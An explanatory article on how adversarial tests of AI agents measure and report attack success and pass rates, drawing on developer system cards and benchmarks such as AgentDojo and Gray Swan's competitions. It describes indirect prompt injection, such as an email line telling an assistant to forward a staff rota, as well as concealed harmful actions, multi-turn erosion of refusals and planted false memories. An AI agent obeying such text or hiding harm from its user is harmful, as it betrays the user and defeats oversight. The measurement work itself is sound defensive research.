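# Adversarial Testing of AI Agents: How Pass Rates Are Produced, Compared and Reported

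## What an adversarial test of an agent is, and what its pass rate counts

In an adversarial test of an AI agent, testers give the agent ordinary work while an attacker tries to make it do something harmful, and they count how often the attacker succeeds. An AI agent here is a language model connected to tools such as an email account, a web browser or a command line, so its output can send messages, delete files or move money. Companies that build models, government institutes and security firms run these tests, and the result often appears in public as a single percentage. It may be an attack success rate, which is the share of tries in which the attacker succeeded, or a pass rate, which is the share in which the agent resisted. Both figures depend on what the tester counts as one try and how the tester combines tries from different kinds of work.

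### How an agent works, and how an attacker reaches it

A language model on its own takes in a prompt and returns a reply, while an agent runs in a loop. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent observes the current state of its task, selects an action, carries it out and reasons over the result before selecting the next one, sometimes for many rounds. The software around the model, called the harness, makes this loop possible. It supplies the tools, standing instructions and permissions, executes each tool call the model writes, and adds the result to the model's input.

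The pasting back creates the weakness because the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email all reach the model as text, and the model has no formal way to tell which parts carry authority. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, use the term "instruction boundary collapse" for the resulting failure, in which the model treats material that should serve only as data as a command.

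An attacker who is also the user can type the request directly. Some ask outright for something harmful, and testers measure how often the agent refuses. Anthropic's system card (a developer's published report on a model) for its September 2026 models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes a test that gave a coding agent 61 malicious requests and 61 permitted ones, ten times each. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the permitted ones. Other users try to persuade the model to ignore its higher-priority instructions, which is called direct prompt injection.

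An attacker with no access to the agent has to plant instructions somewhere the agent will look, such as a web page, a shared file or an incoming email. This is called indirect prompt injection. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, also uses the term "agent hijacking", and its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) traces the problem to the same missing boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted data. Here the user is the victim, and the attack is easy to repeat. In an example from Anthropic's card, an email with hidden instructions is sent to a thousand inboxes and compromises every agent that summarises it and follows the instructions.

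Direct and indirect attacks can produce very different failure rates for the same model. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. The attacks themselves also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the route alone. A tester who pooled both into one "prompt injection" rate could get almost any rate between the two by changing the mix. According to the article, the percentages are shares of test attempts and do not give the probability of a breach in real use.

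Researchers described indirect injection in 2023. The test suites InjecAgent and AgentDojo followed in 2024, and *NetInjectBench* (2026) lists both as influential. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) recounts that, around that time, evaluators began to separate the user's legitimate task from the attacker's goal and to measure both.

### One run, step by step

Suppose Marta, a fictional bookshop owner, asks her email assistant to summarise her unread messages. A tester has put six messages in her simulated inbox. Five are ordinary. The sixth looks like a delivery notice, but its last line is an instruction for any assistant reading it to forward the shop's staff rota to an outside address. The inbox, Marta's request and the attacker's goal make up one scenario.

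The harness starts the run by giving the model its standing instructions, a list of tools (list the inbox, read a message, send a message) and Marta's request. The model writes a call to list the inbox, and the harness returns six subject lines. The model then opens the messages one by one. When it opens the sixth, the planted line is added to its input, alongside everything it has already read. The model may then write a call that sends the rota, or it may carry on with the summary, perhaps adding a warning that one message contained odd instructions. The run ends when the model replies to Marta.

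A judge, which may be a program, another model or a person, then checks whether the outbox holds a message to the outside address and, separately, whether the summary covers the five ordinary messages. Each check has a yes-or-no answer, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Rota stayed in the mailbox | Rota went to the outside address |
|---|---|---|
| **Good summary** | Task done, attack resisted | Task done, attack obeyed |
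| **No usable summary** | Neither | Attack obeyed, task lost |

The agent sends the rota in two of the cells, and the upper one is worse for Marta because she sees a good summary and has no reason to check her outbox. Some testers require this kind of concealment before they count an attack as successful. In the public competition behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and the run also met criteria for concealment. If the agent had sent the rota and openly told Marta, the attack might have missed those criteria and been counted as a failure.

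A run in the "neither" cell also counts as a pass. The agent may have got stuck on the third message or refused to touch the inbox at all, so Marta has no summary, but the agent never sent the rota. A pass can therefore reflect incompetence. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that the more capable models of that time tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that this was because weak models often botched the attacker's task even when they followed the injected instructions. That pattern has not held up as a general rule. In the 2026 competition, robustness was more closely related to model family and training method than to capability.

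### Success, pass and utility

An attempt is one run of the agent against one attack in one scenario. A language model's output varies from run to run, so testers often make several attempts per scenario. They can then calculate the attack success rate in two ways. The attempt-level rate is the share of all attempts that succeed. The scenario-level rate, more descriptively called the "at-least-once rate", is the share of all scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds.

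The two can lie far apart. When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. Two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, in two different scenarios. The attempt-level rate was 0.07% and the at-least-once rate was 2 in 14, or about 14%. In the coding test, also at 200 attempts per scenario, the figures were 9.26% of attempts and 31 of 40 scenarios, or 77.5%. (An older model, which takes over when a safety classifier blocks a request, answered most of the requests in that second test, so the result describes the combination more than Fable 5.1 itself.)

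With *k* attempts in every scenario, the at-least-once rate is at least the attempt-level rate and at most *k* times that rate. It reaches the upper limit when no scenario has more than one success, because each success then breaks a different scenario. This happened in the computer-use result, where two successes broke two scenarios and the ratio was 200. The two rates are equal when each scenario breaks on every attempt or on none. The ratio between them therefore reflects how the successes cluster, and a reader who has only one of the rates and doesn't know *k* cannot work out the other.

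The pass rate is 100% minus the attack success rate, measured over the same unit. If 6% of attempts succeed, the pass rate is 94% of attempts, but this doesn't directly show the share of scenarios in which the agent held out. Publishers differ on which of the two rates they report. VentureBeat pointed out in June 2026 that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives a robustness score, where higher is better, while Anthropic reports attack success rates, where lower is better.

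The denominator of a pass rate should include only runs in which the agent encountered the attack. If Marta's assistant stops after the fifth message, it never reaches the planted line, so the run doesn't test its resistance. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic excluded such runs by computing its rate as a percentage of the attacks that each model encountered. Including them can cause a large error. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes a defect that dropped 91% of attack payloads before the agent saw them but still counted every one as a trial, which would make any agent look robust.

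An agent that refuses all work would pass every adversarial test, so testers also report utility, the share of user tasks that the agent completes. They measure it without an attack to see how well the agent does its job, and with an attack present to see how much of that performance remains. A drop in utility under attack leaves the user worse off even when the attacker's goal fails.

However, papers define "utility under attack" differently. Debenedetti and colleagues credit a run only if the agent solves the user's task without any adversarial side effects. *Learning to Inject* (2026) scores each pairing of a user task with an attacker's goal, and gives full marks if any attack achieves the goal while the user's task still gets done. The run in which Marta receives her summary and the rota leaves the mailbox scores 0 under the first definition, while its pairing scores 1 under the second.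 A high value is therefore good under the first definition, but under the second it may mean that attacks succeed unnoticed. Reports can avoid this ambiguity by scoring the task and the attack separately and publishing the counts in all four cells of the table above.

### Five rates from the same 400 runs

Even when the terms are defined, one set of runs can produce several different headline figures. In an invented example, a tester is testing an agent that writes code, handles email and browses the web. The tester has written 80 scenarios and makes five attempts in each, 400 in all.

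| Category | Scenarios | Attempts | Successful attempts | Attempt-level rate | Scenarios broken at least once | At-least-once rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 200 | 0 | 0.0% | 0 | 0.0% |
| Email | 24 | 120 | 6 | 5.0% | 4 | 16.7% |
| Browsing | 16 | 80 | 18 | 22.5% | 7 | 43.8% |
| All | 80 | 400 | 24 | 6.0% | 11 | 13.8% |

From this table a tester could take any of five attack success rates and print it as the result.

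| Rate | Calculation | The question it fits |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0% | 24 of 400 attempts | How often did one attempt succeed, across the suite as the tester composed it? |
| 9.2% | Average of 0.0%, 5.0% and 22.5% | How often would one attempt succeed if attacks fell equally on the three kinds of work? |
| 13.8% | 11 of 80 scenarios | In what share of scenarios did at least one of five attempts succeed? |
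| 22.5% | 18 of 80 browsing attempts | How often did one attempt succeed in the agent's weakest category? |
| 43.8% | 7 of 16 browsing scenarios | In what share of scenarios in the weakest category did at least one of five attempts succeed? |

All five are correct. Expressed as pass rates, they range from 94% down to about 56%, and a press release could accurately report either figure. Readers can be misled when they use the rate to answer a question it does not fit. For instance, someone about to let the agent browse the open web may read "94% pass" and assume that the figure includes browsing on equal terms.

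The 6.0% figure weights each category by the number of attempts the tester happened to make in it. Coding supplied half of the attempts and none of the successes. If the tester had written 16 coding scenarios instead of 40, again with no successes, the same agent would have had 24 successes in 280 attempts, or 8.6%. Averaging the three categories' rates removes this dependence on category size, but equal weights are also a choice, and they suit a user whose exposure is split evenly among the three. Someone who knows more about where attacks will come from could take other weights from a probabilistic threat model, which states how likely each kind of attack is.

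The rate is 13.8% rather than 6.0% when scenarios are counted instead of attempts, regardless of category. This difference matters most where an attacker can easily try again. In nine of the 16 browsing scenarios, all 45 attempts failed, while in the other seven, 18 of 35 succeeded. The risk in these runs was therefore concentrated in fewer than half of the browsing scenarios, which the overall browsing rate of 22.5% of attempts doesn't show. Successes were less frequent in the four email scenarios that broke, at 6 of 20 attempts.

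The coding row's zero successful attacks in 200 attempts is a good result, but it does not show that the true rate is zero. A confidence interval (a range of true rates that fit the counts) would show how high the rate could plausibly be. The row also covers only the attacks that the tester thought to write.

The zero in the coding row is the relevant figure for a company that will use the agent only to write code, since the 6.0% mostly reflects work it will never assign. A company that plans to let the agent browse unattended, on pages that strangers can edit as often as they like, should start from the 43.8%.

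## Deciding what the rate should measure, and over how many attempts

A tester who chooses among five correct rates after seeing the results can choose the most flattering one. It is safer to decide before testing what real-world quantity the rate should estimate (the estimand) and design the runs around it.

### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use a clinical trial to explain the difference between a measured result and a claim based on it. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those figures describe the people in the trial, but a doctor who concludes that the new treatment is better is making a claim about other patients, whose survival rates the trial only estimates. Similarly, a 6% attack success rate describes one batch of runs, but saying that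 one agent is safer than another is a claim about attacks that nobody has run yet.

To say exactly what a rate estimates, the tester needs what Chouldechova and colleagues call a probabilistic threat model. It has three parts:

- Success criteria, which define the outcomes that count as harm. For Marta's email assistant, the criterion might be that the staff rota reaches an outside address.
- A distribution of attacker goals, meaning what attackers want and how often they want each thing. Some will be after the rota, others after customer records or a fraudulent payment.
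- Conditions, which cover the attacker's access, resources and information. An outsider who can send Marta one email is in a different position from a supplier who shares a folder with her.

The tester also has to choose how to combine several attempts at one goal into a single result. The term "attack success rate" obscures this choice because it sounds like a share of attacks, when many published rates are shares of goals.

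Chouldechova and colleagues work with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to comply with a harmful request, but they intend the framework for other adversarial tests too. In an agent test, each scenario specifies the attacker's goal and environment.

The distribution of goals is the hardest part to fill in. Most testers give every scenario equal weight, but real attackers can choose which kind of attack to use. If one kind works on Marta's assistant and other attackers learn of it, they will use it too, and the average over all scenarios will understate the risk. A tester can allow for this by putting more weight on the scenarios where the assistant does badly, or by making the result on the worst scenario the estimand, though either choice needs a stated reason.

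Some adversarial testing doesn't need an estimand. A team that is only looking for examples of failure can stop at the first one it finds, because one successful attack proves that the weakness exists. The framework applies once someone turns the results into a rate and compares it with another rate.

### What makes two rates comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for a fair comparison, one of which is conceptual coherence, meaning that the two estimands must be quantities that it makes sense to compare. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would fail this requirement. They found the same fault in published jailbreak research, including a paper that compared a method given 392 tries per prompt with a method given one.

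The other requirement is measurement validity, meaning that the test must measure the estimand it claims to measure. A test can fail this requirement even when its definitions are perfect. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" prompts from an earlier jailbreak study by Chu and colleagues, who had reported success rates above 80% on two OpenAI models for prompts about political activities. Only one of the ten prompts in that category asked for something that clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed, so a model that answered all ten would have looked very unsafe while doing little wrong.

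The software defect described earlier, which kept most attacks from reaching the agent, is a validity failure of a different kind. A judge that makes more mistakes on one system's runs than on another's can also make the systems appear to differ when they don't. More runs would not help in any of these cases, because they would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong quantity.

### Choices to fix before the first run

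For an agent test, four choices settle most of the estimand.

| Choice | Main options | Marta's test |
|---|---|---|
| System | Bare model, model with safeguards, or whole product | The assistant as sold |
| Attacker's knowledge | Nothing about the deployment, its instructions and tools, or the test scenarios themselves | Knows that the shop uses an assistant, but not its instructions |
| Budget | Number of attempts, and whether the attacker sees the outcome of each | Ten emails, with no feedback |
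| Unit | Attempt, session or scenario | Scenario broken at least once |

Together, the entries in the right-hand column define the estimand as the share of goals that an outsider who has not seen the assistant's instructions would reach at least once in ten emails.

Whether the tested system includes safeguards can determine whether the headline figure is zero. In Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, attackers had ten attempts in each of 129 browser scenarios. They broke 11 scenarios when the model ran without safeguards and none when it ran in "auto mode", which checks incoming content for hidden instructions and blocks dangerous actions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* led with the zero, then explained that it holds only with auto mode on. The result without safeguards, however, describes a configuration that no customer has, because Claude Cowork, the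 product in which Anthropic ran the test, always checks incoming content.

Safeguards can also raise an attack success rate. In its card for Opus 5, Anthropic reported that 0.56% of attempts succeeded without safeguards on a coding test with 40 scenarios. Its September card gives 2.68% for the same model and test. By then a classifier meant to stop cyber misuse was running, and it had passed 57% of Opus 5's answered requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that is easier to attack. Anthropic attributes the differences between its models on this test almost entirely to these hand-overs, so they probably explain the rise for Opus 5 too. The 0.56% is the right figure for someone studying how well Anthropic trained Opus 5, but a customer whose requests pass through the classifier needs the 2.68%, or the 0.39% that Anthropic measured after adding its checks for injected instructions.

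The attacker's knowledge made an even larger difference. Gray Swan, the security firm that supplies this test's automated attacker, trains the attacker on the same 40 scenarios it later attacks. Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive threat model, since real attackers usually don't know the target deployment and risk detection each time they retry. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. On the same scenarios, the stronger version succeeded against Opus 5 in 90.93% of attempts, up from 2.68% for the earlier one. Each figure measures the robustness of Opus 5 only against the attacker used.

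A budget of "ten attempts" is also incomplete unless the tester says what changes between attempts. The attacker might send the same email ten times and rely on the model's randomness, work through a list of ten different emails, or rewrite the email after each failure, and each procedure has its own success rate.

### How the rate grows with repeated attempts

Let *p* be the probability that one attempt succeeds in a given scenario. The agent resists that attempt with probability 1 − *p*. If *p* stays the same and the outcome of one attempt has no effect on the next, the agent resists *k* attempts in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once with probability

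1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p* = 5%, the agent resists all ten attempts with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the attacker has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once.

The formula is correct for one scenario under those assumptions. It gives the wrong result when *p* is the average success rate of a whole suite, because success rates differ between scenarios. In the three invented suites below, 5% of single attempts succeed on average.

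| Suite of 20 scenarios | 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario breaks on 5% of attempts | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| Five break on 20% of attempts, fifteen never break | 5% | 22% | 25% |
| One breaks on every attempt, nineteen never break | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Retrying doesn't help the attacker in the last suite, because the one weak scenario breaks on the first attempt and the other nineteen never break. In the middle suite, retrying helps at first, but only five scenarios can be broken.

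The correct calculation applies the formula to each scenario with its own *p* and then averages the results. This average can't be higher than the result of applying the formula to the average *p*, because further successes in a scenario that has already broken add nothing to the count. It also can't be lower than the one-attempt average. If the one-attempt average is 5%, the at-least-once rate after ten attempts can therefore be anywhere from 5% to 40%, and only data from the individual scenarios can narrow that range.

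Real results can come close to the bottom row. When Anthropic ran the computer-use test described earlier on Opus 5, without safeguards and with extended thinking, 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, about nine of the 14 should have had at least one success, but all 15 successes came from a single scenario.

The average can also stay the same while the at-least-once rate changes. Chouldechova and colleagues gave 100 harmful prompts to two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 chat model under 49 sampling settings, and drew 49 responses to each prompt under each setting. The share of individual responses that complied stayed near 20% across most settings, and changed only at the highest temperatures (higher temperatures make a model's output more random). But the share of prompts with at least one harmful response in 49 rose as the output became more random.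 The extra randomness made many of the easier prompts less likely to succeed, and raised others from almost no chance to a small one. Even a prompt that succeeds 1% of the time has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 tries.

Extrapolating from a few attempts to many is risky for the same reason. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100 on a Gray Swan benchmark. With 4.7% as its input, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is close to the measured rate, but 99% for 100, which is far too high.

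The formula can also give too low a figure. An attacker who learns from each failure raises *p* from one attempt to the next, and may then do better than 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* predicts from the first attempt. Working through a list without repeats helps too. If exactly one of 20 planned emails works, and works every time, an attacker who sends ten different ones has a 50% chance of including it, while one who picks at random each time for ten emails, allowing repeats, has a 40% chance. But the formula can give too high a figure if a defender notices the third strange email and blocks the sender, because the attacker then makes fewer attempts than planned.

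A tester can avoid the formula by measuring the at-least-once rate directly. One way is to make exactly *k* attempts in each scenario and count the scenarios with at least one success. A less wasteful way is to make more than *k* attempts and calculate what share of all possible groups of *k* attempts would contain a success. Suppose two of ten independent attempts in a scenario succeed. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten, and 56 of those groups contain neither success, so the estimate for three attempts is 64 in 120, or 53%. Putting the observed 20% into the formula would give 49%. That method gives estimates that are too low on average, because the success rate it uses is estimated from only ten attempts. The tester repeats the calculation for each scenario and averages the results.

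This only works if the tester has kept the count of successes for each scenario. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often define the success rate ambiguously, and that outsiders can rarely correct a comparison afterwards unless the researchers logged their results in fine detail.

### Rates from 3% to 100% in one competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest to break AI agents, which Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. They attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. In each deployment, the attacker had to cause a specific harmful behaviour, such as leaking another patient's medical records. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and a little over 60,000 succeeded.

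That is about 3.3% of attempts. Yet Zou and colleagues also report attack success rates near 100% on Agent Red Teaming (ART), the benchmark they built from the contest. Several other rates from the same project fall in between.

| Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 3.3% | Attempts in the contest that succeeded |
| 12.7% | Successful attacks in the contest, divided by user sessions |
| 20% to 60%, depending on the model | Behaviours that one attack from the benchmark brought about |
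| Near 100% for most models | Behaviours brought about within 10 to 100 attacks from the benchmark |
| 100% | Behaviours that contestants brought about at least once on every model |

The rate rises from 3.3% to 12.7% because the denominator changes from attempts to sessions. A session can contain several attempts, so there are fewer sessions, and each success raises the rate by more.

The next increase, to between 20% and 60%, comes from the choice of attacks. The 1.8 million attempts in the contest included first guesses, failed experiments and variations on unworkable ideas. For the benchmark, Zou and colleagues filtered successful attacks through a stricter automated judge and kept up to five for each combination of behaviour and model. This left 4,700 attacks, about one for every 380 contest attempts. A single attempt in the benchmark therefore represents an attacker who already has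 a collection of proven attacks.

The rest of the increase comes from allowing more attempts. With ten attacks per behaviour instead of one, most models failed on nearly every behaviour. These figures can all be right because each estimates a different quantity. The 3.3% is how often contestants succeeded while they were still searching for attacks that worked, and the figure near 100% is how often an attacker who already had their best attacks could succeed within a few dozen tries.

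Conditions changed even within the contest. OpenAI's o3 model joined late, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it, because attackers had already had time to practise on the other models.

In a talk that December, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou (2025) gave both ends of the range, a 100% attack success rate on all the agents and one policy violation in every 25 chats. The 100% means that every agent failed at some point under sustained attack by many people. An audience might instead take it to mean that the agents always failed, and take the second figure to mean that they usually held. The 100% is a serious result for a company whose agent faces the public, but it doesn't show how long an attack on that company would take.

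Such a figure can quickly stop being useful. Anthropic has stopped reporting ART results because its models had resisted nearly all of the attacks for several releases, so the results differed too little from one model to the next.

### Fifteen attempts at Claude Opus 5

Anthropic replaced ART with Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark, which grew out of the public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran. In the card for Opus 5, the benchmark had 28 scenarios and used 1,130 attacks that were chosen because they worked on several models. Anthropic gives the probability that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 or 15 attempts. For Opus 5, it is 0.2% for 1 attempt and 2.0% within 15.

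The reported 2.0% for 15 attempts is weak evidence that the successes clustered in a few vulnerable spots. Putting 0.2% into the formula gives 3.0%, but rounding accounts for much of the gap. A printed 0.2% could stand for anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, which gives a range of 2.2% to 3.7% for 15 attempts, and the reported figure is just below that range.

The table adds other models from the same card and results from the September card, which uses a larger set of attacks. The last column shows what the formula predicts, allowing for rounding.

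| Model | 1 attempt | Within 15, reported | Within 15, if equally weak everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Card for Opus 5** | | | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 2.2–3.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 6.5–7.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37–38% |
| **September card** | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.7–2.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 5.1–6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 7.9–9.3% |

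OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest case of clustering. Attackers succeeded on 3.1% of single attempts. If the model had been equally weak in every scenario and against every attack, they would have succeeded within 15 attempts about 38% of the time, nearly twice the reported 20%. Some of the benchmark's scenarios or attacks must therefore have worked far more often than others. A reader who estimated the 15-attempt rate from the 3.1% alone would have judged the model much too harshly.

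Fable 5.1 shows no sign of clustering. Anthropic reports five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. At that rate, the formula predicts 0.7% within ten attempts and 1.0% within 15, exactly the figures Anthropic reports. However, clustering would be hard to detect with only five successes.

Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% on the earlier card to 4.8% on the later one, although the model was the same. Between the two cards, Gray Swan enlarged the benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic also began requiring outside testers to leave its misuse classifiers on, so an older model answered some of the requests. Anthropic found that switching to the older model did not weaken its models on this benchmark, so the new scenarios and attacks are the likelier cause. On the same attacks, Fable 5.1's rate was 1.0%, nearly four-fifths lower than Opus 5's 4.8%. Comparing that 1.0%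 with Opus 5's 2.0% from the earlier card would make it seem that the newer model had only halved the risk.

The most robust non-Anthropic model in the September card was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% within 15 attempts. Most others were between 24% and 53%. These models ran on their public endpoints, with whatever safeguards their developers had in place, while the Claude models ran without their specific protections against prompt injection. The comparison therefore mixes different kinds of system, although the missing protections would normally count against Claude. Anthropic released a newer model, Fable 5.2, on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

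### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A user who relies on an agent every day needs it to work consistently, unlike an attacker, who needs only one success. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k") to measure this consistency. The benchmark has agents serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline, and pass^k is the probability that an agent completes a task correctly in all *k* independent tries, averaged over tasks. Researchers still use pass^k, for instance in *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks.

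Yao and colleagues contrasted pass^k, the probability that all *k* tries succeed, with pass@k, a code-generation measure of the probability that at least one succeeds. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run ten candidate programs through automatic tests and keep one that works. But a customer who wants a refund isn't helped if the agent would have handled the request properly in nine other conversations. As *k* grows, pass@k never falls and pass^k never rises.

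In the 2024 results, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single try, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, GPT-4o would have succeeded eight times in a row only about 2% of the time. The actual figure was far higher because it completed some tasks almost every time.

In security testing, an attacker who needs only one success is in the same position as the programmer, so the at-least-once rate is pass@k with the attacker's goal as the task. If the task is to resist the attack, pass^k is the share of scenarios in which the agent resisted all *k* attempts, which is 100% minus the at-least-once rate. In the invented suite of 80 scenarios from earlier, at least one of five attempts succeeded in 11 scenarios, so the agent resisted all five in the other 69.

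Using "pass@10" to measure resistance would make almost any agent look safe, because an agent that gives in to half of all attempts still resists at least once in ten with probability 99.9%. A report that uses either symbol should state whose success it counts, and whether "pass" means that the agent completed the user's task or resisted the attacker.

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Will the agent do this job correctly every time the user asks? | pass^k on user tasks |
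| Can an attacker who may try *k* times get through at least once? | At-least-once rate over *k* attempts |
| How many victims should an attacker expect from one try at each of many targets? | Attempt-level rate |

The value of *k* also depends on the question. For Marta's own use, it might be the number of summaries she asks for in a month. For an attacker, it is the number of emails one person could send her before she or her mail provider noticed.

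The last row of the table covers an email sent once to each of a thousand inboxes. If the mix of inboxes resembles the mix of tested scenarios, the expected number of victims is a thousand times the attempt-level rate, or two at a rate of 0.2%, whether or not the weaknesses cluster.

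## Building the scenarios and collecting the attacks

After fixing the estimand, the tester builds a test to measure it. In roughly this order, the tester chooses the environments and tools, writes the user's tasks and the attacker's goals, decides where hostile text can enter, collects attacks, removes duplicates and checks how realistic the result is. Each step can change the final percentage, often in ways that readers of the published figure can't detect.

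### Environments, tasks and goals

AgentDojo, from 2024, is old for this field but shows the parts of a test suite clearly. Debenedetti and colleagues built four simulated environments: a Slack team, a travel agency, a bank, and an office workspace with email, calendar and cloud storage. Each environment stores its current state, such as every email or payment, and offers tools that read or change it. The researchers wrote some of the fictional data by hand and generated the rest with language models, whose output they checked.

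They wrote the tools as ordinary code. An earlier benchmark, ToolEmu, avoided that work by having a language model simulate the tools, but an injection that hijacks the agent might also work on the model simulating the agent's inbox.

Each user task has a request, a function that checks whether the agent fulfilled it, and a list of tool calls that would complete the task. The list shows which items the agent has to read, so the tester can plant the attack in one of them. If Marta asks for a summary of her unread messages, any assistant that does the whole job will read an attack planted in an unread message, but it probably won't read one planted in last year's archive.

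Each attacker goal also has an instruction, a check and a list of tool calls. AgentDojo's goals take between one and twenty steps and range from sending a harmless email to leaking a security code. The test cases pair every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment.

| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
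| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| All | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

This crossing produces many cases from a small set of tasks, but the 629 cases contain only 27 harmful goals. Each workspace goal appears in 40 cases and each banking goal in 16, so a plain average over cases gives leaking a Facebook security code two and a half times the weight of sending the user's money to the attacker. These weights depend on the number of user tasks in each environment, not on how much harm each goal would cause.

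The tester should also confirm that the agent can carry out each goal. AgentDojo does this by running the goal alone, as if the user had asked for it, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). If the agent fails even then, its failure under attack is not evidence of resistance. The suite now has over 900 combinations, according to the same paper, so results from 2024 and 2026 may cover different cases, and testers should report which version they used.

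Researchers still rely on AgentDojo. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models on all four of its environments, and *METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) calls it the most popular benchmark for indirect prompt injection. Its age matters mainly because the wording of its original attacks has been public since 2024, so developers have had two years to train against it. Wang and colleagues point to several defences that reported near-zero attack success on benchmarks such as AgentDojo but did much worse in harder tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes an automated attacker, reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, scoring too close to perfect for the tests to be informative.

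AgentDojo's environments have stayed useful longer than its attacks. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) kept the tasks but replaced the fixed attacks with a program that writes new ones and reworks those that fail. The program found injections that worked against Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, in all six broad classes of technique it tried. To interpret "tested on AgentDojo" in a current report, a reader therefore needs to know which attacks the tester used.

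### Where the hostile text enters

The tester must plant the attack somewhere an attacker could write. An outsider can write the body of an email, a product review or a comment in shared code, but can't change Marta's own request or the timestamp the mail server adds to a message.

Wang and colleagues count a goal as an attack only if it goes beyond what the text's owner is entitled to decide, a condition that earlier suites mostly left out. The sender of a junk email that the agent happens to open is a bystander with no role in the task, so any attempt by the sender to redirect the agent is an attack. A supplier whose invoice Marta wants to pay is a participant and is entitled to set the price, so an assistant that pays an inflated invoice has been given bad data but hasn't obeyed an injected instruction. An instruction in the invoice to send another supplier's payment to the same account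 would be an attack. A suite without this rule can record ordinary work as a successful attack and make the agent look worse than it is.

Many companies let their browsing agents open only approved sites. Chen, Toyoda and colleagues (2026) point out in *IPI-proxy* that such agents can't reach the hostile pages in existing benchmarks. Lifting the restriction for the test would mean testing a different system. *IPI-proxy* instead uses an intercepting proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the web and inserts hostile text into pages from approved sites.

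Each scenario so far has had one planted text with one chance to work, but an attacker can also spread an attack over several texts or several turns of a conversation. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 644 such cases in 28 environments, and most of the environments come from AgentDojo and other existing suites. In some cases, a malicious user wears down the agent's refusals over several messages or splits a harmful job into steps that look harmless. In others, hostile text in the environment gradually shifts the agent's objective, leads it to the harmful action through plausible intermediate steps, or plants false "user preferences" in its memory for later.

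Before accepting a scenario, Jiang and colleagues checked by hand that the goal was clear, that a program could score it and that agents did reasonably well without an attack. They also required that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 consistently refuse the harmful task. This refusal check is a quick way to confirm harm, but it probably favours GPT-5.1, also one of the tested models, because it removes any harmful task that GPT-5.1 would have carried out on request.

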